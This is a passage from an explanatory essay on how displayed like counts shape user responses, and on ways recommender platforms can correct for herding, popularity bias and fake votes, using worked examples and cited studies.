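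| Influence weight s | Count always visible | Hidden from the first 100 viewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 510 | 590 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 300 |
| 0.75 | 14 | 134 |

The delay helps most when people follow the count closely. At s = 0.75, hiding the count from a tenth of the viewers makes the final total more than nine times as informative.

Delaying the display of counts also weakens fake votes. In the earlier contest between two loaves, with counts visible and s at 0.5, ten fake votes kept the less appealing loaf, A, ahead until about choice 6,760. If the site had hidden the counts for the first 250 real choices, A's lead would on average have disappeared before anyone saw it. The cheater could wait until the counts appeared, but ten fake votes would then only bring A level with B.

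These calculations assume that people see both loaves equally often. A site that sorts by votes would also have to randomise the order during the delay to keep the first votes independent.

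## Can a ranking model be trained to discount the effect of visible counts?

A platform could keep displaying a count, rather than hide or delay it, and train its ranking model to allow for the count's effect. This would require a causal estimate of how likely a user would have been to like a post if the displayed count had been different.

### Giving every post the same count

A simple version of such a model uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a like. Log-odds are convenient because separate influences can be added together:

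log-odds of a like = m + v + k ln(1 + c)

Here m is how well the post matches the user, v is the effect of its position on the screen, c is the displayed count, and k is how strongly people respond to that count. The platform trains the model with the real positions and counts. When it ranks posts, it gives the model the same position and count for every post, so only m determines their order.

Suppose k is 0.12. That is roughly what Epstein and colleagues found for shares, since an increase of 0.007 per log unit at a sharing rate of about 6 per cent comes to 0.12 in log-odds. A loaf with 50 likes and a bagel with 20,000 appear in the same position, and the platform sets both counts to 1,000:

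| | Loaf | Bagel |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed likes | 50 | 20,000 |
| Predicted like rate with the real count | 9% | 12% |
| The same in log-odds | −2.31 | −1.99 |
| Change from setting the count to 1,000 | +0.36 | −0.36 |
| Predicted like rate at 1,000 likes | 12.4% | 8.7% |

The bagel ranks first on the ordinary prediction and the loaf on the adjusted one. Changing the reference count would not change the adjusted order, because it would shift both posts' log-odds by the same amount. The reference count can matter if k differs between posts, or if the platform adds up predictions for several actions, as X does.

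The correction reduces likes at first. Users still see the real counts, so 100 showings of the loaf bring 9 likes, while 100 showings of the bagel would have brought 12. A team that judges the new ranking by a week of engagement may conclude that the correction has made the feed worse.

The formula also needs a separate term for whether a count appears at all. ln(1 + c) is zero both when a post displays a zero and when it has no count, but people may respond differently to the two. On Yourfeed, a displayed zero seemed to discourage people from sharing false posts but not true ones, so the new term might have to vary with a post's accuracy.

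### Why ordinary logs mislead

The hard part is estimating k. Posts with high counts usually get more likes per viewer, but often because they are better.

Suppose people ignore counts, so the true k is 0. A good post and a dull one each reach 10,000 people. The good post gets 1,500 likes (15 per cent) and the dull one gets 500 (5 per cent), so their log-odds of being liked differ by 1.21. If a model attributes that difference to the counts, it estimates k at about 1.1. Setting both counts to the same value then gives the posts the same score, which removes a real difference in appeal.

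Comparing a post only with itself as its count grows avoids this error but can introduce another. A post often reaches the author's followers first and strangers later. If 20 per cent of followers like it and 8 per cent of strangers do, the like rate falls as the count rises, and the model wrongly estimates that high counts discourage likes.

*Social Influence in Social Advertising* (Bakshy, Eckles and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar problem in two large field experiments on Facebook. Some adverts named the user's friends who had liked the advertiser's page. In the first experiment, Facebook randomly varied how many friends an advert named, from one to three. In the second, it randomly showed either one friend's name or a neutral message of similar size.

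Naming more friends in an advert increased clicks and likes, but the size and shape of the effect differed substantially from estimates based on ordinary logs. Friends tend to have similar interests, so someone with three friends who like a page may already be keen on it. Users whose close friends had liked a page were more likely to respond even when the advert named no friends. The adverts showed friends' names rather than total counts, but a high count is also a sign that people with similar tastes liked the post.

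Outsiders can't randomise a platform's display, but they can sometimes find a natural experiment. *When Sheep Shop* (2018) compares two websites' ratings of beers whose first rating happened to be high on one site and low on the other. Later ratings tended to be higher on the site where the first rating was high, and the effect was still noticeable after 20 or more ratings. The beers were the same on both sites, so their quality can't explain the difference.

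### Adding random variation

A platform can do better by randomly changing the counts users see. It could raise the displayed count by 10 per cent for some viewers and lower it by 10 per cent for others. Any difference in like rates between the two groups would then be due to the count.

Measuring the effect of small changes to the count requires a lot of data. With a like rate of about 10 per cent and k at 0.12, the two groups' rates would differ by only 0.2 percentage points. By the sample-size formula used for the news posts, the platform would need about 300,000 views in each group. If it doubled the count for one group and halved it for the other, it would need 6,300 in each. Both figures are too low because the same users and posts recur in the data. Bakshy and colleagues allowed for this by resampling users and adverts separately to calculate their margins of error.

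A large platform can easily collect even 300,000 views by pooling them across posts to estimate one shared k. Estimating a separate k for each post would take that many views per post, far more than the platform can expect.

Doubling a count means showing people a false number. A more honest approach would be to show each viewer the post's true count from a randomly chosen earlier moment, such as a minute or a day ago. Viewers would then see different numbers for the same post.

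The platform could also hide all counts from a random group of users. In the feedback model, this group can be smaller when people follow counts more closely. At an influence weight of 0.25, 510 viewers who don't see the count would give as precise an estimate of private appeal as 1,000 who do. The platform would need 134 at a weight of 0.5 and 14 at 0.75.

The group that doesn't see counts has to be chosen at random, unlike the Instagram users who choose to hide them. Some of the group should also see posts in random order, because otherwise the posts they look at would still depend on likes from people who do see counts.

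### Inverse propensity weighting

The most common correction for unequal exposure is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each like by the probability that the user had the chance to respond to the item, called the propensity. *Unbiased Top-k Learning to Rank with Causal Likelihood Decomposition* (2022) explains that weighted clicks match an item's relevance on average if the propensities are correct.

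For the earlier bagel at the top of a list and loaf in the middle, with like rates of 10 and 12 per cent among people who look, the method gives:

| | Loaf | Bagel |
|---|---|---|
| Users who opened the list | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Probability of looking at the item | 0.2 | 1 |
| Likes | 24 | 100 |
| Weight of each like | 5 | 1 |
| Weighted likes | 120 | 100 |

The weighted totals correctly put the loaf first. However, each of the loaf's likes now counts five times, which also multiplies the random variation in its total by five. The standard deviation of that total is about 24, compared with 9 for the bagel. If one user in a hundred looked at an item, each of its likes would have a weight of 100. Many methods therefore set a minimum propensity, known as clipping, which makes the result more stable but brings back some of the original bias.

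Wrong propensity estimates also cause errors. If the platform wrongly estimates that 30 per cent of users looked at the loaf, the loaf gets only 80 weighted likes and the bagel ranks above it again.

Many methods have to guess. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting*, explain that the usual estimate is an item's interaction count divided by the most popular item's count. For the loaf this gives 24/100, or 0.24, which happens to be close to the true 0.2. But dividing the loaf's 24 likes by 0.24 gives 100, the same as the bagel's total, because the formula gives every item the same weighted total whatever its quality. A model can still learn which users prefer bread to bagels, but the totals no longer indicate that the loaf is better.

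Zhu and colleagues reduce these problems by mixing each item's propensity with the average for all items. Training starts with equal weights and moves gradually towards full weighting. They tested the method on six datasets, including Amazon books, Yelp and Netflix, mostly with test sets in which every item appears equally often. They measured recall, here the proportion of a user's test items that the model puts in its top 20. On MovieLens-10M, a set of film ratings, plain weighting cut recall from 0.175 to 0.135, while the new method raised it to 0.198.

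Weighting by exposure also doesn't correct for a count that changes people's answers. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) describes the equivalent problem for position, called trust bias, in which people click on a highly ranked item partly because they trust the ranking. Suppose this trust adds 3 percentage points to the bagel's like rate, bringing it to 130 likes. Everyone has looked at the bagel, so weighting leaves its total unchanged, ahead of the loaf's 120. The platform must first subtract the 30 extra likes. A high displayed count could add likes in the same way, and the platform would need an experiment to learn how many to subtract.

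### Separating interest from popularity

Some methods try to learn from ordinary logs how much of each click is due to popularity. An early example is DICE, from Zheng, Gao and colleagues' *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding* (2020). Many recommenders, including Phoenix at X, match a list of numbers for the user with one for the item. DICE gives every user and item two lists, one for interest and one for conformity, and adds the scores from the two matches.

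A click doesn't show why someone clicked, so DICE compares items of different popularity. If someone likes an obscure loaf and passes over a famous bagel, conformity can't easily explain the choice, so DICE uses it to train the interest lists. If they like the bagel and pass over the loaf, the reason could be interest or conformity, so DICE uses that choice only to train the conformity lists and the combined score.

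*Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes PDA, a method closer to the count-adjusted model. PDA multiplies the match between user and item by the item's recent popularity raised to a power γ. In logarithms, this is a match term plus γ times the log of popularity, so γ works much like k. Zhang and colleagues train the whole formula, then drop popularity and rank by the match alone. They choose the γ that best predicts held-out choices, but a causal estimate of γ would need random variation.

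*Post-hoc Popularity Bias Correction in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (Islam, Zheleva and Wang, 2025) corrects a model for popularity bias after training. The model is a graph neural network, which represents each user and item as a list of numbers, called an embedding. It passes information between users and the items they have interacted with, which spreads the influence of popular items especially widely. The method estimates how much popularity contributed to each past interaction, uses those estimates to find the direction in which popularity has shifted each embedding, and removes the embedding's component in that direction.

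The table compares the methods by their gain in recall over the best competing method in each study:

| Method | Test data | Gain in recall (top 20) |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | Film ratings, resampled to make items more equal | 12% to 23% |
| PDA's training, ranking by match alone | Users' choices in the next period | 29% to 104% |
| Islam and colleagues | Random or nearly complete exposure | 3%, 5% and 186% |
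| Zhu and colleagues | Items equally or more equally common | −4% to +22% |

None of these methods uses the count shown to the user. They infer popularity from the logs or the trained model and treat it as a sign of influence. An item can be popular because it is good, because the platform showed it often, or because people copied one another. The logs record all three as interactions, so a method that reduces the effect of popularity may be removing the effect of any of these causes.

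The choice of test data also affects which method looks best. When Zhang and colleagues tested DICE on users' next choices instead of on a rebalanced set, it did no better than a plain model. On the same test, PDA improved when they put predicted popularity back into the ranking, with recall on data from the video app Kwai rising from 0.014 to 0.029. But users' next choices also depend on what the platform shows and what other people like, so predicting popularity raises a model's score on this test. On a rebalanced test, a method can score better by lowering popular items that deserve their popularity.

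Random exposure avoids both faults. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) points out that a random sample of ordinary logs is not enough, because popular items dominate the logs. Islam and colleagues used three datasets that come closer to random exposure. In one, people rated 16 randomly chosen coats, and in another they rated 10 random songs. The third recorded how nearly all of 1,411 users responded to each of 3,327 short videos.

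Their largest gain was 186 per cent, on the videos, where popularity was most uneven. The gains were only 3 per cent on the songs and 5 per cent on the coats. A version of inverse propensity weighting came second on the coats, but on the videos it did worse than making no correction. These tests measure how well a method handles unequal exposure. Researchers would also need to vary the counts users see to test a correction for visible counts.

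Some newer work tries to avoid randomisation. Islam (2026), in *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback*, describes a method for position bias that first uses each item's features to predict where an older ranking system would have placed it. The method then feeds the difference between the predicted and actual positions into the click model as an extra input. Islam reports better rankings than existing corrections on three benchmark datasets and one industry dataset.

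A platform could try the same with counts by predicting each post's count from its features. But the unexplained part of the count would include appeal that the features miss, such as a particularly good photo, as well as luck and copying. Without random variation, the model would struggle to separate that appeal from the luck and copying.

More data may not help either. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) examines community moderation, where contributors rate notes and a platform estimates each note's helpfulness from the pattern of ratings. If contributors lean towards the consensus they expect, the estimates for some notes stay wrong even with unlimited contributors and notes. Hiding the count might not prevent this, because contributors can anticipate the consensus without seeing it.

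### What labels without counts gain and lose

Responses from a random group that sees no counts are closer to a fixed proxy. But if counts make people more discerning about what they share, as on Yourfeed, this group's shares are a worse guide to accuracy. A platform that trained on them would then avoid the effect of users copying each other, but would also lose some of the discernment that counts encourage.

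The platform may not have to choose. The counts on Yourfeed improved discernment even though they were random, and shares from people who see random counts are also a fixed proxy by the definition used here. The count-adjusted model can do something similar with real counts if the platform sets every post to the same displayed count instead of to no count. This works only if the model has learned how people respond when a count is present, which requires random variation among users who see counts.

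The gain in discernment was clear only for shares, so the platform might lose little by using the group without counts if its model learns mainly from likes. It might lose more if the model gives shares a high weight. It would be sensible to measure accuracy separately in both groups.

Neither kind of label removes direct fake votes. Suppose 1,000 real people in the no-count group see the loaf and 120 like it. If 30 fake accounts in the group also like it, the rate rises from 12 to 14.6 per cent. The correction doesn't remove the fake likes because the count didn't influence them, so the model treats them as private appeal. The platform could fill the group with trusted, long-standing accounts, but those users may have different tastes from newcomers.

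Clickbait also remains a problem, because pleading for engagement in a caption raises m, the quantity the platform ranks by. To correct for that, the platform needs a different kind of label, such as a survey answer or a Trust button.

### Changing the number on the screen

A platform can also reduce the effect of visible counts on votes by changing what it displays. Delaying the count protects the first votes, as the feedback model showed, but other changes can work for as long as a post is up.

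One approach is to give recent responses more weight in the displayed figure. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems*, model product ratings in almost the same way as the feedback model treats likes. After fitting their model to real data, they calculate that favouring recent ratings would bring the displayed summary to the true average opinion 41 per cent faster on Amazon and 62 per cent faster on TripAdvisor, where herding was stronger.

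In the feedback model, the platform could display a weighted share of likes, giving the first response a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on. At an influence weight of 0.5, the displayed share after 1,000 viewers would then be as informative as about 250 independent viewers, compared with 134 without the weighting. If nobody follows the count, the same weighting makes the share from 1,000 viewers only as informative as 750 independent viewers.

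The weighting has a larger effect on early fakes. In the contest between the two loaves, the false lead from ten planted votes would disappear from the display before choice 300, whereas with equal weights it lasts until about choice 6,760. But a fake vote cast late has about twice the weight of an average one, so cheats would learn to wait. Xie and colleagues prove that the effect of any finite number of fake ratings eventually disappears in their model, but the proof doesn't cover a cheat who keeps adding more.

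A second option is to display coarse bands, such as "under 100", "100 to 999" and "1,000 or more". Small leads within a band then have no effect on viewers, but crossing a boundary has a large effect. Suppose a post has 95 likes, and viewers treat the first band as about 30 likes and the second as about 300. With k at 0.12, five bought likes would raise the post's like rate from 10 to nearly 13 per cent. If the site displayed exact numbers, they would raise it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

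The boundaries would help the platform estimate k, though. A post with 99 likes is probably about as good as one with 101, yet viewers see different bands. The platform could compare many such pairs to measure how people respond to the display, without showing anyone a false count. This method would fail if cheats often pushed posts just over a boundary, because the posts on either side would no longer be alike.

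Removing suspect votes before they are displayed is more valuable than deleting them later, when real people have already followed them. In the contest, the false lead lasts in proportion to the number of planted votes, so if a filter caught eight of the ten in time, the lead would end at about choice 1,350. The platform would have to hold back new votes while it checked them, and it would sometimes discard real ones. It should also leave the suspect votes out of the training data, because the model would otherwise still learn from them.

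Epstein and colleagues make the bolder suggestion that platforms could display artificially low counts on low-quality posts. They offer this as an alternative to deleting posts, which raises free-speech concerns, or attaching warnings, which can make posts without a warning seem more accurate than they are.

They also mention the main objection, that people may stop believing the counts. People who post would probably notice first, because they could compare the public number with their own notifications. If users then ignored all counts, lowering them would achieve nothing, and accurate posts would lose any benefit from their real counts. The proposal also depends on the platform knowing which posts are poor, and a platform that knows this can rank them lower without displaying a false number.
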